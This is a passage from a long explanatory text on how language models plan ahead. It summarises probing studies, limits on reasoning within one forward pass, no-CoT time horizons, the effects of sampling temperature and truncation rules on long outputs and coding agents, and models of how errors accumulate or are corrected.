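| Source of the new paragraph | Similarity | Related subject | Shared details |
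|---|---|---|---|
| Activations copied into a blank context | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Activations mapped to text | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full earlier text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

A blank context with no activations scored 0.20 for similarity. Adding the first five tokens of the real paragraph raised this to 0.50, so the activations at the break helped about as much as those five tokens. They indicated the subject much better than the details. When Pochinkov and colleagues tried to predict an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt, 54% of the outlines matched the subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal detail.

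Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma 2 9B and texts that change subject at a paragraph break, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. They copied the activations from single tokens around the break into a blank context, then compared what the model wrote with the original second paragraph. Over 20 pairs of subjects, the average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans a paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

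But this method could miss a plan that the model formed earlier. Activations from the middle of a sentence about blockchain will make the model continue that sentence, and the text may end before it gets to architecture. The model may also not need to keep the next subject in its activations. If the prompt names both subjects, attention can retrieve the second one at the break, just as a model can infer again from the text that Mara wants to leave.

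### Horizons that depend on the task

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured distance without training a probe to predict a particular property. They compressed all the activations from a prompt into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same with the final-layer activations behind each later token, and calculated how much the first code reveals about the second. This quantity is called mutual information:

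I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that codes a and b occur together, p(a) and p(b) are their separate probabilities, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the codes are independent, the fraction is always 1, so its logarithm and the total are both 0. If each side has two equally likely codes and they always match, the total is log 2, or one bit, enough to decide between two options.

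Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models on different kinds of text. For sentences from an artificial grammar, the information in the activations about upcoming text fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, the model read the connections in a network of points and wrote a route from start to goal. Here the information remained high for later points on the route. On short routes, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as we would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. The models had the same design, so the difference in horizon came from what the text required.

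Each path-finding problem had two correct routes and a decoy that shared no intermediate points with them. When a model wrote one correct route, the prompt's activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, which the model got right 60% of the time instead of 92%, the ratio fell to 1.45. So the network computes something about routes it does not take, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" available. The measure captures only a statistical connection, so it doesn't show that later forward passes use the information.

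### Inside written reasoning

If the activations already contained a complete plan, written reasoning would add little. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations at each point in a model's reasoning to predict the coming tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on these tasks.

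In one task, the model has to determine whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, which it does by counting the occurrences one by one. After the second-to-last count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 51% in both the smaller model and Qwen3-32B, no better than chance. After the last count, the probability rose to 97% in the smaller model and 94% in Qwen3-32B. The models had not worked out the total in advance. This is an extreme case, because each further occurrence flips the answer. But the same thing happened when the model had to decide whether two points in a network were connected. The probe could detect the answer only after the reasoning had traced a complete path or loop.

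On questions about general knowledge and common sense, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. These predictions were right less often than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning, so Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as a rough impression, not the result of a worked-out plan. Even so, when they let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning if the early signal indicated high confidence, average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points. The model skipped its reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the counting problems.

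Specific wording was predictable over an even shorter distance. With the smaller model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. Wording was predictable further ahead in tasks such as counting, where the reasoning repeats a fixed pattern.

The results on length also suggest that probes of whole responses may detect cues in the input, such as its size, rather than a plan. In the counting task, the probe predicted the length of the reasoning well, but only because a longer sequence takes longer to count. In the task about connected points, length depends on the path between the points rather than on the size of the input, and the predictions were poor. Dong and colleagues may have measured similar cues when they predicted the number of steps in a maths solution, since a problem with more quantities usually takes more steps.

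### Predictions that improve as the text grows

A plan may also be easier to decode from a model's activations later in a text than at the start. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, to guess the heights of random adults in the UK, one after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses with greedy decoding, each beginning with a different height. They used regression to predict later guesses from earlier activations. Overall, the predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead.

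They then kept the distance at eight tokens, or three guesses ahead, and compared different points in the sequence. As the models wrote more numbers, the regression explained more of the variation, reaching nearly 80% for Llama and almost 100% for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues attribute this to the difference between text that people write and text that the model would write. At first the context is a human prompt, so the model is uncertain what sort of response should follow, and its general habits have more influence. Its first plan may therefore be a mistake that it replaces as it writes. As its own output fills the context, the model becomes less uncertain and the plan stops changing. This fits G. and Lindsey's finding that an assistant is much less uncertain when reading its own replies than when reading web text.

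The height experiment has simpler explanations. Greedy decoding often leads to repetition, and a model that has started cycling through the same few heights is as predictable as one that counts in twos. The regressions may also look better than they are, because each fitted thousands of activations to only 69 sequences. That alone wouldn't explain why the fit improved, but a growing number of repetitive sequences would. Any accumulating text can also narrow what comes next, whoever wrote it, just as each "quietly" in Mara's story made sneaking more likely than bribery.

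Their second experiment partly separates these explanations. The models were given 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and continued the list with 64 of their own. They then generated more numbers with only their own 64 as context. If a model's own text helps it to plan, its first new number should be closer to the true mean after its own numbers than after the real samples. For Llama, this was so when the true mean was 10: the first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. But when the true mean was 30, the average moved further from it, from 29.4 to 33.7. Qwen showed no significant difference at any of the seven means.

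So there is only weak evidence that models plan better because the text is their own. More plausibly, accumulated text of any origin makes later output more predictable. A probe could then predict Mara's next move better on page three than in the opening line because fewer plots still fit the story, even if the network did no more planning there. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test ordinary prose.

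### Counting dependent steps

A probe can find information about a distant event without showing how many steps the model took to compute it, so measuring planning depth requires a different test. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a task in which the number of steps is known. A star graph has a central point, the source, with several branches of equal length. The model sees the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with the source and the end point of one branch. It must name the first point on that branch without writing any reasoning first.

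Suppose the connections are 9–2, 7–5, 1–8, 4–9, 5–1 and 7–4, the source is 7 and the target is 2. Both 5 and 4 are next to the source, and nothing about either point alone indicates which is right. Tracing the path back from the target gives 2, 9, 4, 7, so the answer is 4. This graph has two branches and a depth of three. The numbers are arbitrary and change from graph to graph, so the model can't memorise the answers.

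Guessing succeeds half the time with two branches but only a tenth of the time with ten. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis therefore converted accuracy into a score for skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of branches. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. They counted a depth as reached if the model was detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches, which is a lenient standard.

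| Model and method | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|
| Small network trained only on this task | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, further trained on this task | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B, further trained on this task | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, further trained on this task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Models trained at depth 5, tested on deeper graphs | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20 |

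The greatest depth tested with written steps was 20, and the models learned it in only 20 training updates. GPT-5.4 was almost perfect at depths 3 and 4. At depth 6 its skill was between 0.36 and 0.76, depending on the number of branches, so it became unreliable before its limit of 7.

Within one forward pass, each step that depends on an earlier one must happen in a higher layer, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the model can do in sequence. Writing down an intermediate result helps because if the model writes "9" after its first step, the next forward pass can use all the layers again for the steps that remain.

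### A limit of training

In these experiments, however, the models had more trouble learning the method than carrying it out. The small network reached a depth of 3 with 8 layers and got no further with 16 or 32, so the number of layers was not the limit. The models trained at depth 5 could handle some graphs of depth 6 to 8, but models trained directly at those depths never did better than chance.

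Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trace the problem to the training signal, which depends only on the final answer. A network soon learns to name a neighbour of the source, which gives it chance accuracy. To do better, it has to follow a branch all the way back, and training doesn't reward it for learning only part of that method. In the small network, accuracy either jumped to almost 100% or stayed at chance while the network memorised its training examples. The larger models showed the same pattern. At depth 5, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two, three or ten.

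This helps reconcile earlier results. In 2024, Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that networks trained on next-token prediction failed completely at such graphs, but they did not examine the shallow ones on which Xu, Jettkant and Ruis succeeded. In 2025, Saparov and colleagues showed that small networks handled at least 15 steps almost perfectly when their training mixed shallow and deep problems. A network that can already take three steps needs only to repeat the same operation to take a fourth, so the easier problems provide the partial reward that is otherwise missing. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026), Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues gave small models a training signal for each step. The models reached 15 to 18 steps on the same kind of graph, and up to 31 with longer training.

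The depths in the table therefore show what models learn on their own when training checks only the answer, not the most a network can do in one pass. More data might have helped GPT-4o, which had only 100 training examples, but the open models had 2,000 to 10,000 and showed similar limits. Ordinary text is probably better training data than a single kind of graph, since it contains short chains of reasoning as well as long ones. It also contains more clues. In a story about a prison, for example, a network can predict that the window is a likely exit even if it can't work out the whole route.

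### Newer models

Models have improved quickly at reasoning without writing. One measure of this is a model's time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated this horizon for models that answer directly, with no chain of thought ("no CoT"). It found that the horizon has doubled about half as fast as the horizon for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the gains since then came from reasoning in text.

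OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.5 on the same set of tests. The follow-up post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra scored 100% on 1,000 questions that require a chain of lookups, including chains of ten, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Astra also scored 100% on a test of causal reasoning, up from 44%, and 55% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from 1%. The chains of ten aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's seven on star graphs, which are a different task, but both tasks require steps that depend on earlier ones.

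Astra's horizon is roughly 15 to 40 minutes by the post's estimate, against about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same project's earlier forecast was that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. However, the new estimate depends on the questionable assumption that Astra would fail all of ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours. The researchers added these tests to narrow the range, because Astra did so well on ten of the tests that the usual calculation gave a horizon of two and a half hours with enormous uncertainty. A commenter objected that the results gave no reason to expect complete failure on tasks of two to four hours, and that Astra's success did not fall with task length in the way the calculation requires.

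Astra's abilities are too uneven for one figure to describe. It solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen number puzzles, and its horizon for KenKen alone was well under a minute. A task that takes a person half an hour may consist of many separate pieces that the network can handle in parallel, while a small puzzle may force it to try one possibility after another. A horizon in minutes therefore doesn't indicate how many dependent steps a model can take.

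Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning or intermediate results. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. Each number gives the network another position at which to compute. This lets it do more work in parallel, but doesn't increase the number of layers that a chain of steps can pass through.

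When Astra writes out its reasoning, it appears to leave out the steps it can do silently. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes a way to make models whose reasoning is normally hidden write it into a custom tool. This text might be a justification composed afterwards, so the researchers first tested the method on open models, where they could compare the text with the original reasoning. In the text from Astra, the model chose a correct approach earlier than other models and wrote down only the crucial steps, apparently having worked out the elementary ones in its activations.

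## What random sampling does to long outputs

Even if the network works out much of Mara's escape in its activations, a random draw still selects each token, and a story of several pages takes thousands of draws. At temperature 1 with no truncation rule, the program draws from the model's own probabilities, so unlikely tokens appear about as often as the model predicts. A higher temperature flattens those probabilities and makes unlikely tokens more common. Even at temperature 0, where there is no draw, rounding differences between two runs can change a token.

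### How many tokens a rule lets through

Suppose "window", "door" and "cellar" have weights of 16, 4 and 1 at temperature 1, as before, and each of 50,000 other tokens has a weight of 0.00001. The others weigh 0.5 together, so the program draws one of them 2.3% of the time. At temperature 2, each weight becomes its square root. The three sensible words now weigh 4, 2 and 1, while the others weigh about 0.00316 each and about 158 together. The program now draws one of the others 96% of the time, although no single one is likely.

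Truncation rules are meant to keep such tokens out. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 29 open models with 1 to 122 billion weights. Top-p 0.9 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%. Min-p 0.1 keeps every token that is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. In Mara's story, both rules keep "window" and "door" at temperature 1. At temperature 2, min-p also keeps "cellar", but top-p keeps almost 45,000 tokens to reach 90%.

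Another rule, top-nσ, uses the scores that the network produces before softmax. It keeps each token whose score is within n standard deviations of the highest score:

uᵢ ≥ max(u) − n · σ(u)

If the highest score is 20 and the standard deviation is 3, the cutoff for n = 1 is 17. A temperature of 2 halves every score, so the highest becomes 10, the standard deviation 1.5 and the cutoff 8.5. The cutoff is halved along with the scores, so the same tokens pass. Temperature only affects how the program chooses among them.

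Roush and colleagues recorded how many tokens each rule kept at every step while ten models wrote stories. The table gives the medians when the temperature is applied before the rule, as it is in most programs.

| Rule | Keeps the tokens that | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 50 | are among the 50 likeliest | about 50 | about 50 |
| Top-p 0.9 | together cover 90% of the probability | 2 | about 90,000 |
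| Top-H 0.4 | keep the set's entropy, a measure of uncertainty, under 40% of the total | 1 | 54 |
| P-less | have a probability no lower than the chance that two separate draws would agree | 1 | 21 |
| Min-p 0.1 | are at least a tenth as likely as the top token | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | score within one standard deviation of the top token | 1 | 1 |

### Coding agents at a high temperature

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems reported in software projects. An agent reads the report, runs commands, edits the code and submits a repair, which counts as a success only if the project's tests pass. Roush and colleagues gave 50 of these problems to Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, and allowed it up to 500 steps on each. They later repeated the experiment, and the table gives the percentage of problems solved in each run.

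| Rule | Temp. 1 | Temp. 1, repeat | Temp. 1.5 | Temp. 1.5, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p 0.9 | 46% | 38% | 0% | 2% |
| Top-H 0.4 | 56% | 36% | 18% | 24% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 46% | 36% | 48% | 42% |
| P-less | 48% | 30% | 58% | 46% |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 52% | 42% | 52% | 56% |

At temperature 1, the rules differ from each other no more than the two runs of the same rule do, so the differences are weak evidence that any rule is better. At 1.5, the agents with no rule or with top-p solved almost none of the problems, while those with the three strictest rules solved about half. In the repeat, the agent with top-nσ also solved 60% of the problems at temperature 2.

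The agents that failed did so because they could no longer write valid commands, not because they lost track of a sensible repair. One stray character can make a shell command unreadable. Across three Qwen3.5 models at temperature 1.5, agents with top-p averaged 6.6 malformed commands per problem, compared with 0.08 for top-nσ. At temperature 2, the program that ran the agents stopped those with the looser rules after three to nine steps. The zeros therefore show that flattened probabilities ruin exact text, but not how long an agent would keep to its plan if its commands still worked.

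The successes are more informative about plans. With a strict sampling rule, an agent could make random choices over a long series of commands and still finish the repair. But it made fewer random choices than a temperature of 1.5 suggests, because top-nσ typically keeps only one token. In the stories, it did so on 52% of steps.

A further test separated the effect of which tokens are allowed from the effect of flattening their probabilities. Four models wrote stories of 8,000 tokens, and the program applied each truncation rule at temperature 1 before raising the temperature. Another model rated the stories out of 10. With min-p, the rating at temperature 3 was 4.6, the same as at temperature 1, whereas the usual order, which raises the temperature first, gave 1.1. Allowing implausible tokens caused the damage, while choosing randomly among plausible ones did no measurable harm to these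 stories. The changed order helped top-p only partly, because its set at temperature 1 already includes many unlikely tokens when the model is uncertain.

The temperature at which an agent breaks down also depends on the model. Gemma-4-31B solved 49% to 55% of 100 problems at temperature 1.5 under every sampling rule tested. Even with top-p, it typically had only one token to choose from. Roush and colleagues suspect this is because the model's design limits how high its scores can go, which keeps its probabilities concentrated, but they did not test this.

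### Drawing from the model's own probabilities

Sampling at temperature 1 is more relevant to ordinary use, since few people run agents at temperature 1.5 and closed assistants often don't let users set a truncation rule. Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but without truncation, the low-probability tokens that Jurafsky and Martin warn about still do modest damage on some long tasks. When nine models answered prompts that asked for at least 2,000 words, 78% of the texts stayed coherent and free of endless repetition without a truncation rule, compared with 90% to 93% with any of the rules. On six tasks with long structured outputs, such as turning a web page into a table, unrestricted sampling scored 23% and top-p scored 29%.

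Neither randomness nor the choice of truncation rule explains why very long stories get worse. Roush and colleagues made ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction by preventing them from ending the text. At temperature 1, the opening passages scored between 4.8 and 5.2 out of 10 under every truncation rule, and the last ones between 2.5 and 2.7. Greedy decoding, which involves no randomness, gave almost the same result, with scores falling from 4.8 to 2.5.

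Most of these stories ended in a loop, repeating the same text until they reached the length limit. This happened in 95% to 100% of stories with the five rules that usually keep only one or two tokens, 56% with top-k and 41% with no rule. On eight of the models, a penalty on repeated passages cut the share of looping stories to between 27% and 38% but changed the ratings by at most 0.2 points, so loops don't fully explain the ratings either.

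The forced length caused part of the problem. In another version, the models could stop at any point, and the program then prompted them to continue. Stories written with a truncation rule now opened at 5.2 to 5.7 and ended at 3.8 to 4.5. Those written with no rule opened lower, at 4.2, but ended at 4.4, and only 4% of them ended in a loop.

The ratings came from a language model that read 1,500 tokens at a time. A second model's average ratings were close to the first's, but neither set measured whether a story kept to its plan. A well-written passage in which Mara has forgotten the window could outscore a dull one in which she is still working on the latch.

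### Repetition when there is no randomness

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, can get stuck repeating the same paragraph because each repetition becomes part of the context and makes another more likely. Random sampling occasionally picks a different token, which can stop the repetition.

The largest test of this, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), processed 172 billion tokens with 35 open models. The models answered questions about collections of documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Roig counted a response as an endless loop if it reached the maximum length without finishing. These loops almost never happened at any temperature with 32,000 tokens of documents, but they became more common with longer inputs, especially at temperature 0.

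| Model | Length of input | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 0.05% |

More than 99% of the 172 billion tokens were input, so this is evidence about long contexts rather than long outputs. Models do produce long outputs when they write out their reasoning. On competition mathematics, Roush and colleagues found that six models solved 30.6% of problems with greedy decoding and 39.6% with top-nσ sampling at temperature 1. On this and a similar set of problems, 50% to 61% of the greedy reasoning ended in a loop.

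Another drawback of greedy decoding is that trying again doesn't help. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, typically drew 1,500 answers to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models and tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. At temperature 0, a model either always solves a question or never does, apart from rounding differences. As the temperature increased, the success rate for almost every question either started at 100% and fell, or started at zero, rose to a single peak and then fell. Many questions of the second kind were easy. The most likely answer was wrong, but a little randomness was enough to avoid it.

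If P is the chance of solving a question in one attempt, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P)ᴷ

With P = 0.3, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, while repeating a failed greedy attempt gives the same failure. Orly and colleagues also tested using different temperatures for different attempts. For at least some numbers of attempts, the best mixture did about 10% better than any one fixed temperature, but most of this advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature to suit the number of attempts. Making several attempts helps only if there is some way to recognise the successful ones, such as a program's tests. Within one long output, there may be no way to tell which branch is better.

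### Modest changes in temperature

Between these extremes, the exact temperature often matters little. One example is Solvent, a model with 8 billion weights that plans how to make a molecule. It works backwards from the molecule to ingredients that a chemist can buy, checks an inventory and revises its route over up to five turns. *Solvent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 500 molecules at each of five temperatures, with responses averaging 7,000 to 8,000 tokens.

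| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful plans | 65.8% | 66.8% | 68.0% | 65.0% | 63.0% |

Only temperature 1 did clearly worse than the best setting, 0.8, scoring 5 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 9.8). This gap may be an overestimate, because 0.8 was picked for having the highest score. Success was not very sensitive to temperature, even though the task has many dependent steps and each attempt involves thousands of random draws. The inventory may partly explain this, because it gives the model a chance to detect and replace a step that won't work.

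In Roig's tests with 32,000 tokens of documents, accuracy at the best and worst temperatures differed by a median of about 2 percentage points. Temperature 0 was the most accurate in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware.

Some models are more sensitive to temperature than others. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer et al., 2026) tested six models on writing programs that simulate mechanical systems, with 1,000 tasks per setting. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed between temperatures 0 and 1, but ministral-3's score fell from 54% to 42%. The other models also did worse at higher temperatures when they answered without much written reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b improved with temperature when it reasoned at more length. A simulation program needs exact names and numbers, so one unlucky token can break it, but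 written reasoning lets the model reconsider before it writes the final code.

### Small differences between runs

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw but doesn't guarantee the same text every time, because rounding depends on the order of additions. That order can vary with the hardware, the software that runs the model, and whether a cache is used.

Roig ran seven models at temperature 0 on both NVIDIA and AMD processors. Overall accuracy differed between the two by 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points, less than the effect of changing the temperature on one machine. Two servers with the same NVIDIA hardware also gave different results. Qwen3 235B invented answers to 24.0% of questions about things not in the documents on one server and 21.6% on the other. Since the program made no random draws, the difference must have come from the computation.

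With the shortest inputs, DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers 14.4% of the time on the AMD servers and 6.4% on the NVIDIA ones. The gap appeared only with those inputs. Roig suspects that it came from the software that ran the model, whose versions were about two months apart, rather than from the hardware.

Individual answers can change more than the average score does, because two runs can each get 90% right on partly different questions. At temperature 1, sampling may select an unlikely token at any step, but rounding can change the output only where the leading tokens are nearly tied. If the tie is between "crept" and "sneaked", Mara's story will probably continue as before, but if it is between "window" and "cellar", the two runs may tell different stories.

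### Finding the points where an outcome is decided

Most random draws can do little to change a plan. Often one token has nearly all the probability, as when the model completes a name. At temperature 1, one token had at least 90% of the probability on 46% of steps in the stories that Roush and colleagues recorded, so top-p 0.9 kept only that token. When more than one token is likely, the choice may be between two words that mean the same thing.

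The same amount of randomness can be harmless in a story but cause many errors in code. Roush and colleagues modified top-nσ so that it always kept at least two tokens. In stories at temperature 2, this cut the share that ended in a loop from 75% to 2% and left quality about the same. With the same change, the share of problems that coding agents solved fell to 42% at temperature 1.5 and 22% at temperature 2. At temperature 2, their malformed commands rose from 0.06 to 9.6 per problem, because the sampler could pick a second token even where only one was correct.

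Researchers find the draws that matter by resampling an output from successive points, which is how they found the switch from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara. If the mix of endings changes sharply between one point and the next, the text in between influenced the outcome. At each token of an answer, Bigelow and colleagues tried up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each, which took about a million tokens for a single answer.

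Researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 30 examples from each of seven tasks and looked for sharp changes in the probabilities of its possible final answers. At least one appeared in 63% of answers on a task that involved joining the last letters of four names, 43% on general-knowledge questions, 27% and 30% on two sets of maths problems, and none on a simple puzzle about coin flips. In one physics problem, the model wrote an equation that gives 8.9, the correct answer. It then started the next number with 9, which had a probability of 54%, instead of 8, which had 29%, and answered 9.8. In a maths problem, the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" changed the most likely answer from $3,528 to $504.

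Sharp changes were rare in stories, at 7%, though the model had to end each story with one of two given sentences. But an answer can avoid a fork only by luck, when the program happens not to draw an alternative that would have led elsewhere. If the chance of such a draw is h at each of n points, the chance of avoiding all of them is (1 − h)ⁿ. With twenty points and a 5% risk at each, that chance is 36%. Bigelow and colleagues estimated average chances between 13% and 33% for their seven tasks, including 27% for the stories. Some of the diverted answers would have been better, so these are not failure rates. The estimates also depend on how large a change counts as a fork.

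### Sentences that redirect the reasoning

Single tokens can be hard to interpret, so other researchers resample whole sentences. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a reasoning model with 14 billion weights on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that included it with continuations in which the model wrote something of different meaning instead. They measured the importance of the sentence by how far the final answers changed:

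importance = Σₐ p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)]

Here p(a) is the share of continuations with answer a when the sentence is present, p′(a) is the share when another sentence replaces it, and the sum runs over all answers. If the sentence makes no difference, the importance is 0. If two answers are equally common with the replacement but occur 90% and 10% of the time with the original, the importance is about 0.51.

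Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that recalled facts or did calculations, even though calculation sentences were the most common. Once the model has selected a formula, it will usually carry out the calculation whichever words it samples. Some attention heads also still focused on the planning and checking sentences long after the model had written them, so a plan in the text remains an input to later steps.

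One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model initially worked towards an answer of 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily until sentence 13, where the model began converting the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model identified the conflict, checked its arithmetic and traced the error to the leading zero.

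These problems were chosen because their outcomes were uncertain, so easier problems would probably contain fewer turning points. But later work has found similar effects elsewhere. *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) cites several studies in which choices at uncertain tokens changed the rest of the reasoning, and others in which single tokens made failure more likely.

*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) compared software agents' attempts that branched from the same step, where one attempt repaired the program and the other did not. Much of a repair is predictable formatting and routine code. For shorter pieces of code, a signal from inside the network, measured at a selected set of "decision tokens", picked out the successful attempt 69% of the time. The same signal measured at the first or last 64 tokens did no better than chance. For longer pieces, the signal at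 the decision tokens also did no better than chance, at 52%, so decisive points are not always easy to locate.

### A new route or a new goal

In the problem about 66666, sentence 13 changed the method but not the goal, which was still to count binary digits. Switching to Mia Sara made the other answer wrong, but the goal was still to answer the question. These studies classify continuations by their final answers, so they don't measure how often a random draw changes a character's goal.

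To tell whether a sampled word or sentence changes a plan's goal or only its route, researchers would have to classify the continuations by aim. Suppose they generate 100 continuations from each of three versions of Mara's story. When she creeps towards the window, she still tries to escape in 97 of them. When she creeps towards the cellar, she still tries in 94, but now through a coal chute. When she goes back to bed because the guard's children would suffer for her escape, she tries in only 20. The word "cellar" changes her route but usually not her goal, whereas the sentence about the children usually changes her goal, even if every later step is sensible.

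Bigelow and colleagues suggest why a single word may change a model's goal more easily than a person's. Someone who means to tell a story about Billy waking up in a hotel, but says "hole" by accident, will correct the word, while a model may go on to tell a story about a hole. In Mara's story, a page about bars, guards and a stolen spoon still makes escape likely after an odd word. At the start of the story, there is no earlier text to outweigh such a word.

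*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to measure that protection. When researchers remove a sentence from a reasoning model's output, the model often brings the same idea back. The paper therefore counts how many times they have to remove the idea before it stops coming back, and calls this count resilience. To apply the test to a story, we could delete the sentence in which Mara decides to leave and generate the rest again. If she soon makes the same decision, the surrounding text supports her aim, and one unlucky draw probably won't end it. If she never does, the whole plan depended on that sentence.

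## Whether mistakes accumulate or are corrected

One unlucky sampled word seldom prevents Mara's escape, but even a tiny risk with each word could add up until few long stories kept to their plans. Whether that happens depends on how often the text goes wrong and whether it can recover.

### The argument for exponential decay

In a debate at New York University in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model is one that writes each token on the basis of the tokens before it. If each token has a probability e of being an error, the probability that a text of n tokens contains no errors is:

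(1 − e)ⁿ

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) disputes the argument but illustrates it with an error rate of 1% per token. At that rate, 37% of texts would be correct after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. A lower error rate only postpones the decline. If the rate were 0.1%, the share of correct texts would fall to 37% after 1,000 tokens and 0.0045% after 10,000.

The formula multiplies the same factor n times, which is valid only if errors are independent and equally likely at every token. It also treats all tokens as equally important, so a clumsy adjective counts as much as a wrong turn in the plot. Finally, it rules out recovery by counting the text as wrong for good after a single error.

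The same formula can support a more optimistic conclusion. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use it to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of a perfect record falls below one half:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When the accuracy of a single step, p, is 99%, H is 69 steps. At 99.9% it is 693, and at 99.99% it is 6,932. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% would look negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

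### Adding a chance of recovery

A small change to the model shows how much depends on recovery. Suppose a text is either on track or off track. At each token, a text on track goes off with probability e, and a text off track returns with probability r. If pₜ is the probability of being on track after t tokens, then:

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − e) pₜ + r (1 − pₜ)

The first term covers texts that stay on track, and the second covers texts that get back on track. Over time, the probability settles at r / (r + e). The table gives the share of texts on track when e is 0.001 and every text starts on track.

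| Chance of recovery per token | After 1,000 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 39.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 56.8% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

With a 5% chance of recovery at each token, a text still goes off track about ten times in 10,000 tokens, but each lapse lasts only 20 tokens on average. The share of texts with no lapse is still 0.0045%. That share matters for a text such as a long serial number, where every token has to be right, but for Mara's escape it matters more whether the story is on track at the end.

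Real errors also differ in how easy they are to recover from. Suppose a model eventually recovers from 99 out of 100 errors but never recovers from the other one, a derailment. If e is 0.001, derailments happen once in 100,000 tokens on average. About 90% of texts avoid one for 10,000 tokens, 37% for 100,000, and 0.0045% for a million. The share of texts still on track again declines exponentially, as in LeCun's argument, but over texts a hundred times as long. How long a model keeps to a plan therefore depends on the rate of derailments, which can be much lower than the rate of errors.

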